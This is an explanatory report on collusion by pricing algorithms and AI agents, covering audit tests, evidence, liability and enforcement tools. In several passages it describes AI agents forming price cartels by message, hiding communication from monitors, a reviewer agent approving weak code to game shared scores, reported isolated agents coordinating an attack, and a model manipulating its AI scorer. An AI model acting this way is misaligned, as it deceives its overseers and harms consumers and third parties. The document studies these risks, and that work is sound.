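In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have particular properties, such as rewarding a rival for keeping its price high and punishing it for cutting the price. The rule is meant for programs that learn to collude without any human agreement. He argues that courts look for communication between people because they cannot observe people's strategies, whereas a program's strategy can in principle be inspected.

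Harrington suggests identifying those properties through experiments much like the ones Calvano and colleagues later conducted. Researchers would let pairs of learning programs compete in simulated markets until some pairs settled on high prices and others on competitive ones. They would then look for features that appear mainly in the high-price pairs. Finally, they would forbid those features and check whether prices fell and whether the programs could still do useful things, such as respond to changes in demand.

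An authority could examine a real program by reading its code or by feeding it invented market data and recording its prices. Suppose two shops charge £10 for the same item and one cuts its price to £9.50. If the other shop's most profitable response that day is £9.80, a program that charges £9.80 is competing. One that charges £9 until its rival returns to £10, and then goes back to £10 itself, is giving up profit now, which makes sense mainly if it teaches the rival not to cut again.

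The authority can tell these responses apart only if it knows that £9.80 was the most profitable price. That requires an estimate of how customers would have behaved, and the firm will have its own estimate. The program may have treated the rival's cut as a sign that demand had fallen, or the firm may have needed to clear stock. The authority could rule out some explanations by repeating the test thousands of times, which it could never do with a human manager.

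A prohibition on harsh retaliation might not have covered the GPT-4 agents, which charged high prices but retaliated only mildly. A broader prohibition would have to cover a general reluctance to start price wars, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary caution.

### Gal's facilitating practices

Michal Gal, a law professor, looks for a solution closer to existing law. In *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019), she accepts that firms may respond intelligently to their rivals and focuses on facilitating practices, which are avoidable acts that make coordination easier. Courts already treat some of these practices as plus factors when deciding whether firms had an agreement.

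Her examples include firms that knowingly choose similar algorithms or similar data when better ones are available, and programmers who, without a good reason, train their software on the same examples as their competitors. A firm might also make its algorithm easy for rivals to read, or lock it so it is hard to change. Locking can help coordination by making a threat believable. A rival has little reason to offer a discount if it knows that a shop's program will match every discount and that the shop cannot quickly switch the program off.

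In each case the firm could give a reason other than coordination. Several sellers may choose the same language model because it is the best, and a firm may lock its program to stop employees from tampering with it. Gal's approach would put more weight on choices that make little commercial sense unless competitors coordinate.

This approach is easier for courts to apply than Harrington's rule, because it concerns what people decided and why, and it resembles the inquiry that *Ethyl* requires. But it covers only firms that did something avoidable to help coordination. Two firms that independently bought the best program they could find, and whose programs then learned to punish price cuts, would still be acting lawfully. Harrington's rule covers those firms, but it depends on tests that researchers have not yet shown to be reliable in real markets.

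### The risk of punishing independent pricing

Critics of both approaches worry about penalizing firms that are only pricing well. A competent seller watches its rivals and expects them to react. A manager may legally decide against a price cut because a nearby shop would match it, and the critics see no reason to forbid a program from doing the same. Posner's later objection to Kaplow also applies here, since a firm would need to know which responses to a rival were legal.

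Harrington's rule partly answers this objection. It would not tell a firm what to charge, and a firm could test its program before using it, much as a carmaker tests emissions. If the authority published the test, the firm might face less legal risk than under a rule about intentions. But the rule's value would depend on which properties it forbids. If it banned every program that lowers its price when a rival does, it would prohibit one of the most ordinary forms of competition.

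A program's owner may also have less control over its strategy than the comparison with a manager suggests. A manager who decides not to start a price war can explain that decision, but the owner of a learning program may have asked only for more profit and not know that the program punishes discounts. A fine would encourage such owners to find out, but it could also discourage small firms from using pricing software, including software that would help them undercut larger rivals.

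The participants in the 2017 meeting urged authorities to change policy gradually because of these drawbacks. They also discussed measures that would not change the definition of collusion, such as examining mergers more strictly in markets where pricing algorithms are common, even if several competitors would remain. Stricter merger review fits both the theory and the Q-learning experiments, in which additional firms weakened coordination, and it would not require finding a firm's pricing unlawful.

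Another approach was to limit how quickly firms could change prices. A discount wins more customers if rivals cannot match it until the next day. But a rule that delays every price change also delays cuts, and some rules restrict only increases. A rule Austria introduced for petrol stations in 2011 limited increases to once a day but allowed cuts at any time, so rivals could still match a station's discount immediately.

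In a 2017 paper for the OECD, Ezrachi and Stucke suggested that officials test such measures in an "incubator", a simulated market where they could see which ones destabilise tacit collusion. The idea has become more practical since researchers began building such markets for language models. But a measure that works on one model may fail on another, so officials would have to repeat the tests as firms changed their software.

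Making algorithms public would be a riskier remedy. The OECD warned that firms could copy one another's published algorithms, which might make coordination easier. It suggested auditing the data that firms use as a cheaper alternative to regulating code. Such an audit could reveal that a firm was using a competitor's confidential figures, but it would find nothing improper if two programs had learned from public prices to keep their own prices high.

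## Proving algorithmic collusion and deciding who is liable

Suppose two online retailers, Alder and Birch, sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20. Each uses an AI agent to set its price and has told the agent only to maximise profit. Neither the retailers nor their agents have any contact with each other. Within weeks both agents charge £32, although competition would have produced a price of about £25. To act, a competition authority would need evidence of how the price came about and a legal basis for holding someone responsible.

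### Examining the software from inside

An authority's methods depend on whether it can obtain the firm's code and data. According to the OECD's summary of a 2021 CMA paper, officials with access can review the code by hand, analyse it without running it, run it on chosen inputs, or study the inputs and outputs the firm has recorded. The paper itself, *Algorithms*, says that in a formal investigation the CMA can demand data, code and documents, and can require a firm to help test its systems.

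Reading code works well for questions about data or human-written rules. In *Mach v. Yardi*, it settled whether the program used one landlord's rents to advise another. It is less useful when a program has learned its own strategy. A Q-learning program's code contains a formula for updating estimates and nothing about punishing rivals, so an investigator reading it would find no intent to collude, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out. Researchers can read the strategy from the program's table of estimates, but the numbers inside a large neural network are far harder to interpret.

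Officials could instead run the program on invented market data, as Harrington suggests. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt this would be reliable. A pricing program may respond to so many variables that officials could test only a tiny share of the combinations, and the real market may produce others they never thought of. A firm could also hide the conditions under which its program colludes, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' real emissions from testers.

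The CMA adds that a program's behaviour may depend on other firms' programs and may change as it learns. If officials tested Alder's agent against a simulated competitor, it might charge £25 only because the simulation did not behave like Birch's agent. Replacing one agent can disrupt coordination, as it did in the *Sticky Collusion* pilot. Officials would therefore have to test both retailers' agents together, with the notes and price history they had at the time.

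### Testing from outside

Without access, officials can still collect published prices automatically (scraping). They can ask real customers to act as mystery shoppers, or write programs that imitate different kinds of customers. Lewis Silkin's *CMA poised to get personal on pricing algorithms* also mentions that officials could imitate a company's web app to submit data of their choice and intercept the result.

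Italy's competition authority used scraping and simulated customers to study air fares between the mainland and Sicily and Sardinia. It found that airlines rarely personalised fares and that most price differences reflected the time of booking and demand. Outside testing is well suited to detecting personalisation because officials can change one detail of a simulated customer and see whether the fare changes.

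The same authority had more difficulty with Amazon's Buy Box, the prominent offer on a product page that most shoppers accept. It found that the algorithm choosing this offer favoured sellers that used Amazon's delivery services. But it had no access to Amazon's internal systems and data, so it could only observe how the algorithm responded to controlled inputs. According to the OECD, such tests may miss much of how an algorithm works, and cannot show how it will behave after it has learned more.

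Collusion is even harder to test for from outside. An official can pose as a customer but cannot easily pose as Birch, whose price Alder's agent reacts to. The authority could scrape both websites every few minutes to see whether one retailer answers the other's price cuts with cuts of its own. It would also need the retailers' sales, costs and instructions, which it could not see from outside, to tell whether those cuts were retaliation or an ordinary response to competition.

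### How the regret test works

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing a seller's pricing record instead of its program. Their test measures *regret*, the extra money the seller would have earned by charging different prices, given its competitors' prices at the time. They regard a seller with little regret as competing, because it was responding to the market about as well as it could.

Suppose Alder's agent charges £32 and sells 50 kettles a day, for a profit of £600. If it had charged £30 while Birch stayed at £32, it would have sold 80 kettles, for a profit of £800. Alder's regret is therefore £200 for each day at £32. The cut might not have raised Alder's profit in the long run, because Birch would have lowered its price too, but the test excludes that reaction by design.

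Let p<sub>t</sub> be the price in round *t*, *c* the unit cost and x<sub>t</sub>(p) the quantity the seller would sell at price *p*. Over *T* rounds, the seller's *calibrated regret* is

R(c) = max<sub>σ</sub> (1/T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> { [σ(p<sub>t</sub>) − c] × x<sub>t</sub>(σ(p<sub>t</sub>)) − [p<sub>t</sub> − c] × x<sub>t</sub>(p<sub>t</sub>) }.

Here σ is a rule that replaces each price the seller used with another, such as "charge £30 whenever the price was £32". Because the rule treats each price separately, a hotel can charge more on busy nights and still pass the test, provided each price suited the nights on which the hotel charged it.

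A simpler test would compare what the seller earned with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period, but a colluding seller could pass it. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it knows will not pay much and matches its rival's collusive price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned it more. The calibrated test detects the collusion because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

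The audit has five steps:

1. The seller records the price and the quantity sold in every round, along with the probability its program gave to each possible price.
2. The authority estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices, using rounds in which the program happened to choose them. If Alder's agent charges £30 at random in one round out of 20, each sale at £30 counts 20 times, which makes the estimate correct on average.
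3. For each price the seller used, the authority finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains.
4. The authority repeats this for every unit cost it considers plausible and keeps the lowest result, since it may not know the real cost.
5. It adds a margin for error, which is larger if the seller provided less data or experimented less. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target level of regret.

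The original test works only if the seller charges each possible price at least some of the time. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop that requirement but count missing evidence against the seller. If Alder's agent never charged less than £32, the authority would assume that every potential customer would have bought at £30, and Alder would probably fail the test.

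The test also needs a great deal of data. With *k* possible prices, a highest price *P*, a target regret *r*, a chance of error β and a lowest probability *q* for any price the seller uses, the accuracy guarantee requires

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/β) × (kP/r)² × (1/q + 1)².

A seller with only two prices that charges each at least 5% of the time would need about 29 million rounds to meet a target of 2.5% of the highest price with a 5% chance of error. That is 11 months of data if it reprices every second, and more than 50 years if it reprices every minute. The formula gives a number of rounds that is always sufficient, so fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that their method mainly suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

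### What a pass certifies

A seller that passes the audit has shown that, at some plausible cost, its prices were close to the most profitable response to its competitors' current prices. This does not rule out an agreement with them. The result also covers only the audited period. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if the coin selected the competitive one.

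Alder could pass while still charging £32 if the authority overestimated Alder's costs. If the authority put the unit cost at £27, it would calculate a daily profit of £250 at £32 and only £240 at £30, so £32 would look like the better price.

Hartline and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation. Two Q-learning programs, with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the limit were 0.006 and the authority accepted 0.3 as a plausible cost, the seller would pass, leaving aside the margin for error, even though nobody had given its program a false cost. To prevent this, the authority could investigate the product's actual cost or require pricing software to record the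 costs that its users enter.

A seller can also pass the test by ignoring information that would lead it to charge less. If Alder can recognise bargain hunters but charges everyone the same price, its record does not show that it could tell them apart from other customers.

Auditing only one seller may not be enough. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a market in which one seller's program has negligible calibrated regret and the other seller uses a fixed mix of prices, whatever happens in the market. Prices stay above the competitive level, and neither seller could earn more by switching to a different program. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail their audit, and that two sellers cannot both have negligible regret while their prices are above the competitive level. An authority would therefore have to audit both sellers.

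Even clearly failing the test would not prove an infringement under present law. The two petrol station owners would fail it because each passes up an otherwise profitable price cut, expecting the other to match it. Hartline, Long and Zhang treat such restraint as collusion and suggest legally requiring pricing algorithms to pass the test. Their proposal partly answers Turner's objection that a seller cannot ignore its rivals' reactions, because a firm can choose to install one of the existing programs that respond only to current conditions.

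But a seller that coordinated with no one would also fail the audit if its program simply priced badly. The proposed justification is that better programs are readily available. That is reasonable for a large online retailer, but switching programs would be a heavy demand on a small shop that lets a general-purpose language model set its prices. Without a new law, a failed audit would at most be circumstantial evidence of an agreement, and weak evidence in a market with only two sellers.

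### Prompts, logs and messages

AI agents built on language models can leave written evidence that older pricing programs did not, because their prompts record what the retailer asked for. An instruction to follow Birch's price upwards would be evidence of Alder's purpose, while "maximise profit" would prove little. Earlier versions of the prompt could reveal more. If Alder had tried two wordings, noticed that one led Birch to raise its price too, and kept that one, it would have chosen the result knowingly.

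The agent's notes might show why it stayed at £32, for example because it expected Birch to match any cut. Such a note would support a finding of tacit collusion but would not show an agreement. The notes may also be inaccurate about what drives an agent's prices, which is why Fish and colleagues altered their agents' notes to see whether the prices changed. With complete logs, an authority could run a similar experiment by returning Alder's agent to an earlier point, changing a note or one of Birch's prices, and seeing what the agent charged. It would need the same version of the model and many repetitions, since a model may respond differently each time.

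Messages between agents would be the most useful additional evidence, because they could show an agreement. The emails in which models proposed price floors in the vending-machine simulations would read much like the poster sellers' correspondence. However, an authority that found no such messages could not rule out contact, since agents can learn to hide information in innocuous text.

None of this helps if the firm has deleted its records or never kept any. In *Algorithms*, the CMA suggests that companies keep records explaining their systems, including design documents that set out each system's goals and assumptions. As a remedy, the CMA could also require a firm to provide continuous data or regular compliance reports, because firms update their software often and a single audit soon goes out of date. A court-appointed monitor like the one in the RealPage litigation would depend on similar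 records.

### Answering for an agent as for an employee

The simplest liability rule makes a firm responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) takes this approach to consumer protection, stating that businesses are responsible for what an agent does even if another company designed or supplied it. It advises them to test the agent before using it, have a person check its work regularly, and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

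Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took a similar view in 2017. She said that companies would be responsible for what their automated systems do.

Under this rule, setting the £32 price counts as the retailers' own act, but that does not make it unlawful. Two human pricing managers who each arrived at £32 by watching the other's website would not have broken the Chapter I prohibition or Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Consumer law would not help much either, because a high price is not misleading if the agent states it accurately. Alder could be liable for misleading its customers if its agent advertised £32 as a reduction from £40 when Alder had never charged £40, but that liability would not depend on what Birch did.

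The rule matters much more if the agents exchange emails and agree on £32. In Europe, a firm is in principle liable for an employee's collusion even if its managers didn't know about it. If a court treated agents the same way, both retailers would be liable, and neither could defend itself by saying it had only asked for more profit.

### Outside providers and what a firm could foresee

A court might instead compare the agent to an outside contractor, which would give the retailers more room to defend themselves. The leading EU case is *VM Remonts* (2016), about bids to supply food to schools in Latvia. One bidder got outside help with its bid. The subcontractor who did the work also prepared bids for two competitors without telling that bidder, and used the first bid as a reference for the other two.

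The Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent provider's part in a concerted practice if the provider was in fact working under the firm's direction or control, if the firm knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it, or if the firm could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

This test does not make Alder and Birch liable if their agents never communicate. The retailers might have foreseen that their agents would avoid a price war, but the test applies only if there is a concerted practice, and the agents' separate reactions to public prices do not amount to one.

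If the agents do agree by email, Alder's liability depends on how it uses its agent. If Alder chooses the agent's goal, gives it an email account and can switch it off at any time, that looks like direction or control. If a supplier runs the agent and Alder sees only the resulting prices, the authority would probably have to argue that Alder could have foreseen the collusion. Published tests have shown leading models forming price cartels, so a retailer that let its agent write to competitors would find it hard to claim surprise. It would have a better defence if it had blocked such messages and checked the logs.

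### The supplier's liability

The retailers' software supplier does not sell kettles, but that alone would not protect it from liability in the EU. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and supplied sales data for cartels among producers of heat stabilisers (additives for plastics), but did not trade in the additives itself. In 2015 the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 101 covers a facilitator outside the market if it intended to contribute to the cartel's aims and knew of the participants' conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

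*AC-Treuhand* would not reach a developer whose model runs both retailers' agents if the agents merely react to each other's prices, because there would be no cartel to facilitate. If the agents formed a cartel by email, the authority would still have to prove the developer's intention and its knowledge or foresight. This would be difficult to prove against the maker of a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use for other tasks. It would be easier against a company that sold pricing agents by promising that competitors would avoid price wars if they all adopted them, which resembles what Cendyn allegedly told the Atlantic City hotels.

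US plaintiffs can also sue a vendor that does not compete with its customers, as the cases against RealPage and Cendyn show, but to prove a conspiracy they must connect the vendor to an unlawful agreement. Alder's and Birch's separate licences would not be enough. Hartline, Long and Zhang take a stricter view. Drawing on a 2022 article by Harrington, they write that it is already illegal for a third party to coordinate sellers on an algorithm known to produce supracompetitive prices. If a court agreed, a developer would take a serious risk by recommending its agent to both retailers after its own tests had shown that such agents keep prices high. But there has been no final US ruling against such a vendor, so the law is less settled than they suggest.

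### Reasonable care and authorisation

In its note for the G7, the OECD found that firms' accountability for autonomous algorithms was "largely unresolved in some jurisdictions" because there were no precedents. It reported suggestions that a firm's liability could depend on whether it took reasonable care and could have foreseen the collusion, or on how far it had authorised the algorithm's use.

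These two standards could lead to different results for Alder. It authorised its agent to choose whatever price earned the most, which covers the £32 price, but it did not authorise the agent to email Birch. If liability depended on authorisation alone, Alder might be liable for the silent coordination, assuming the law prohibited it, but not for an explicit cartel.

A standard of reasonable care avoids that result. A court could consider whether Alder tested its agent against other agents, restricted whom the agent could contact, and looked into why its margin on kettles had risen. But the silent case would still require a law that made the outcome itself unlawful, such as the prohibition Harrington proposes. Care would also be hard to judge without records, and if the law did not require Alder to keep its agent's logs, its best defence might be to delete them. The OECD's November 2025 paper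 discusses the need for auditability and oversight as part of the problem of attributing liability.

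## What the enforcement record offers against collusion among AI agents

Researchers who study the risks of many AI agents acting at once often start with markets, where courts and economists have already described software that keeps prices high. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call markets the "quintessential case" of collusion between parties that would normally compete. But they define AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and many of their concerns don't involve prices.

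### How safety researchers use the pricing cases

Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol study as evidence that systems already in use can learn to collude without anyone intending it. They write that the results "strongly suggest" that the stations' algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. This claim goes further than the study, which found higher margins but could not observe how the algorithms set prices.

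Their larger concern is AI safety. Several proposed methods for controlling advanced AI have one system check another, for example by looking for flaws in its work. These methods fail if the two systems cooperate. Models that each seem safe might also get around their safeguards together by dividing a harmful task into steps that look innocent individually.

Later work has kept this broader meaning. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the term "AI collusion" to agents with complementary incentives that cooperate against social or legal objectives. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, work out how the tools that authorities use against human cartels, such as fines, leniency and auditing, might each apply to AI agents.

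Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the precedent is imperfect. A simple program may not intend to collude. Agents can also coordinate through shared training as well as through messages, which may blur the line between explicit and tacit collusion. And some agents may have no competing interests.

The precedent's biggest weakness is that AI agents may not have competing interests. Cartel members are tempted to undercut one another, and much of competition policy works by increasing that temptation. Leniency rewards the member that betrays the others, and secret bids let a member cheat without the others noticing in time. If two agents already want the same outcome, neither has anything to gain from betraying the other.

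### Doubts about the comparison

The law professor Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, favours strong enforcement against shared pricing software. He calls such software "the perfect cartel manager" and thinks the Ninth Circuit wrongly decided the Las Vegas hotel case. But he writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. A reader of his essay asked whether firms could be liable if they only tell their agents to maximise profit, and the agents then communicate and learn to avoid price competition. On Hovenkamp's account they could not, unless a court treated the agents' communication as an agreement between the firms.

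It is also unclear what counts as collusion outside a market. Competition law can presume that rivals should not coordinate their prices, but no such presumption applies to most groups of AI agents, because people deploy them to work together. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. For example, agents that divide up deliveries may be saving fuel or avoiding the customers who are hardest to serve, and their messages might look much the same in both cases.

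Even in markets, a strange price doesn't prove cooperation. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both prices for a biology textbook reached $24 million. This looks more like a feedback loop than collusion, since neither seller could have expected to profit from it, though Hammond and colleagues present it as an amusing case of collusion.

Some researchers doubt that enforcement will matter much because they expect engineers to prevent collusion among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues attribute to Eric Drexler the view that developers can readily avoid collusion by restricting agents' communication, training data and objectives. They reply that very few studies have tested whether safety methods withstand collusion. Until more do, Drexler's view supports trying these restrictions but is a poor reason to neglect enforcement.

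### Rivals' agents that share data

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two kettle retailers, both let their agents use a service that collects retailers' daily sales and stock levels and returns a forecast. The enforcement record covers this case better than any other. In the EU and the UK, exchanging this data may itself be illegal. The CMA warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect that a recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information. A US plaintiff would still have to show a connection between the retailers.

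AI agents complicate this because they may choose their own data sources. If Alder gives its agent a budget and asks for better forecasts, the agent might subscribe to the service and upload Alder's sales figures in return, without any employee reading the terms. Unlike the landlords that used RealPage, Alder might have no employee who knew about the pooling. A European authority could argue that Alder should have foreseen what its agent would do, but a US plaintiff would have little evidence of a common plan.

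Companies can reduce this uncertainty by controlling what their agents exchange. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, a law firm's commentary on a CMA paper about AI agents, suggests auditing the data that passes between agents, including data that reaches a competitor's system indirectly. It also suggests having lawyers approve any arrangement in which an agent deals with a competitor's system. An authority could later ask for those approvals, which would provide some of the evidence that is lost when companies use agents.

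The need for such evidence may grow. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, expects collusion through a data analytics company to be more effective than collusion through a traditional hub, and harder to prove as a violation of Section 1.

Limits on shared data look promising but have not been tested directly with AI agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language-model agents charged 22% more than the competitive price when conditions were equal, but only 7% more when one had better access to data than the other. A rule like the one in the RealPage judgment would take the same data away from every seller, leaving them with equal access, so the experiment does not show how far their prices would fall.

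### Rivals' agents that bargain in plain language

If Alder's agent writes to Birch's agent and they settle on £32, the case resembles the poster cartel except that no person made the deal. The Sherman Act requires an agreement but, as Hovenkamp points out, does not specify who must agree. His point is about software vendors and does not establish that two programs can form an agreement for firms whose managers don't know about it.

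The CMA appears willing to take that step, or one close to it. According to Greenberg Traurig, the CMA's paper describes a risk that agents could collude or exchange information even if the people behind them have agreed to nothing. If an authority attributes the agents' messages to the retailers, as it would an employee's emails, it has both an agreement and a written record of it.

Human approval may help less than companies hope. In PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Raises Alarm Bells for Antitrust Regulators*, an antitrust lawyer named Suarez says that agents could one day reach real anticompetitive agreements, but that people still have to approve most of what today's agents do. His example is a diner who confirms a pizza order. The diner can see whether the order is right, but a manager at Alder who approves a price of £32 sees only the price and would have to read the agent's correspondence to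 discover the deal behind it.

Companies also cannot simply forbid contact with rivals' agents, because competitors often have lawful business with each other. Suppose Alder runs out of kettles and its agent asks to buy 200 from Birch. Birch's agent agrees to supply them at £24 each if Alder sells them for at least £30. This is an ordinary wholesale order except for the clause restricting Alder's retail price. A filter that blocked every message about prices would also block the order, while one that allowed supplier negotiations would let the clause through.

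An authority might also have to search millions of routine messages to find one such clause, and researchers have shown that AI agents can hide their communication from the people or systems monitoring them.

### Rivals that use the same foundation model

Alder and Birch may share no data and exchange no messages, yet run their agents on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many companies build on. This is likely to be common. PPC Land's *France flags lock in risk* reports that the French competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. The OECD expects a greater risk of collusion when firms rely on a common model provider, and discusses this alongside hub-and-spoke arrangements.

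The model's developer would be an unusual hub in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy because, unlike RealPage, it may not know what its customers sell. Alder and Birch have each bought access from the same company, but this does not amount to an agreement with each other. Mondaq's *Agentic AI* predicts that the market for agents will raise harder questions about such arrangements.

Additional facts could supply the missing connection. The developer might train its next model on both retailers' conversations, so that each would benefit from the other's confidential pricing plans. Or the retailers might choose the model together. Without such facts, a court would be asked to find a conspiracy among businesses that merely bought a popular product.

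Public knowledge of the risk might eventually change the legal position in Europe. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) suggests that once an authority has exposed a vendor that coordinates its customers' prices, those customers can reasonably foresee further collusion and may become liable if they keep using the vendor. This reasoning works for a vendor that deliberately coordinates prices, but it is harder to apply to a model that merely tends to avoid price wars, because there is no scheme for a retailer to join.

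The same review proposes that authorities find out which firms use each pricing vendor and perhaps limit how many competitors may share one. For example, if six retailers sold most of the country's kettles, a rule might allow no more than two of them to use any one model. An authority could enforce this against a specialist such as RealPage, which has a list of the landlords it serves. It would be much harder with a foundation model, because a retailer may reach the model through several layers of other companies' software.

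A limit might not lower prices either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that when a larger and a smaller language model competed, one led and the other followed, which made collusion more stable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested models from different vendors and concluded that mixing them does not in itself reduce collusion. It found that the tendency to collude is a property of the individual model, and that one participant can determine how high or how stable a market's prices are.

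If that is right, limiting how many firms share a model could do harm. If all six kettle retailers share a model that prices competitively, a rule that forced four of them to switch could bring in a model that keeps prices high and leads the others to raise theirs. An authority would do better to test how each model prices than to count how many firms use it.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes tests of this kind. It argues that the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts is too unreliable to serve as evidence of collusion, so regulators should instead observe how agents behave in simulated markets and certify them before they make real market decisions. Its experiments with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggest that preventing collusion takes considerable effort. Certification would not require proof of an agreement, so it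 suits shared models better than a conspiracy case does. But it would require new legislation, and the results would be only as reliable as the simulated markets.

The French authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has so far chosen milder measures. Its *AI agents* (2026) recommends close monitoring, open standards, and services that work together and let users take their data elsewhere. These steps should make it easier to switch models. But common standards could also make it easier for rivals' agents to contact one another, so measures against concentration may increase opportunities for explicit collusion.

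### Agents that work for one deployer

Suppose a software company has one agent write code and another review it before release, and scores both on how many features they finish. The reviewer learns to approve weak code because that raises both scores. The agents are cooperating against their deployer's instructions and at its customers' expense, which is collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the term.

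Competition law would not treat coordination between one company's AI agents as collusion, because a firm cannot conspire with itself. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's decision in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld and its wholly owned subsidiary, Regal Tube, had tried to obstruct a new competitor in steel tubing, and a jury found that the two had conspired. The Court overturned the result because a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary have the same economic interests, so they are not independent competitors when they cooperate. It took the same view of employees who carry out their own firm's policy. The reasoning applies even more clearly to two AI agents that work for one company, because they, unlike a parent and its subsidiary, are not separate legal persons.

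EU law reaches the same result by treating companies under common control as a single economic unit. In *Viho v Commission* (1996), a wholesaler complained that the pen maker Parker had told its subsidiaries to sell only in their own countries. The Court of Justice held that the ban on anticompetitive agreements did not apply, because the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide how to behave in the market.

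These rules depend on who controls the economic decisions, so rivals cannot avoid them by hiring one contractor to set their prices. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that teams were capable of conspiring through a jointly owned company because each remained a separate business with its own interests. Likewise, Alder and Birch would still be separate firms if one vendor ran both retailers' pricing agents. A single company can also break monopoly rules if its agents exclude competitors, but it would need substantial market power, which the software company may not have.

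Collusion among AI agents may also involve no price to measure. Economists can compare the kettle's £32 price with the £25 that competition would have produced. Weak code has no competitive price, so the company would need a different benchmark for each task, such as the share of faults that an unconnected reviewer finds in the same code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Computer misuse and negligence law are far more relevant to this incident than cartel law, because all the agents belonged to one deployer and no market price was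 involved.

### Which tools could carry over

Competition authorities' investigative powers would be useful well beyond markets. But an authority needs legal grounds to open a case, and agents approving each other's weak code would not provide them. Another body would need similar powers and different grounds for using them, such as a serious incident. It would also need records, and Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, actions and changes to stored memory from the start.

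Fines transfer less easily, because they work by making an offence unprofitable. If collusion on kettles earns Alder an extra £300,000 and the CMA has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, a fine would have to be at least £3 million to remove the expected gain. If Alder's turnover is £20 million, the CMA could fine it at most £2 million, since the limit is 10% of turnover. Better detection would help more than harsher punishment, because at a one-in-five chance of discovery, a fine of £1.5 million would be enough.

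The software company gains nothing when its agents deceive it, so it already has a reason to stop them. A fine would make more sense when the agents harm outsiders, because the company might otherwise spend too little on preventing it.

Idowu and colleagues also discuss penalising the agents themselves. In a simulation by Chica and others, Q-learning programs lost reward when they charged more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared once the penalty was large enough. The choice of average would matter in practice. If Alder and Birch both charge £32 and the regulator averages only their current prices, neither is above the average, so neither is penalised. An agent might also learn to avoid triggering the penalty while still colluding in another way.

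Punishing an agent also raises a problem of identity, because a developer whose model has been banned from a marketplace could make a small change and offer it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to sanctions. It matters much less when fining the deployer, which usually has a registered name, assets and a reputation that survive a software update.

Limits on shared information have a clear counterpart outside markets. When container shipping companies announced future price increases, the European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding intentions. Similarly, the software company could prevent its two agents from sharing memory, or hide each agent's identity from the other. Someone has to decide which information is harmful. In a market, this is often future prices or confidential sales. But a code reviewer has to see the code, and blocking its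 questions to the writer might make the review worse.

The monitor in the RealPage case can inspect one company's programs with human staff, but a large group of agents may interact millions of times a day. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest using other AI agents as overseers, with occasional random audits. They also want the team that improves the agents' performance to have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion, much as RealPage does not choose its own monitor.

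An AI overseer brings back the problem that worries safety researchers, since it may fail in ways a human monitor would not. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on documents about manipulating other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and never when told that it was a human. Because the researchers had supplied the idea, the experiment does not show how often models would do this unprompted, but it does support keeping some human audits.

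Leniency has been one of the most productive tools against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, and GB eye's confession exposed the poster sellers' collusion. The simplest leniency policy for AI agents would reward a deployer that discovers and reports collusion by its own agents. This requires the deployer to know what its agents are doing and to face a penalty if it stays silent. Outside competition law, a regulator could reduce the penalty for an incident that is disclosed early.

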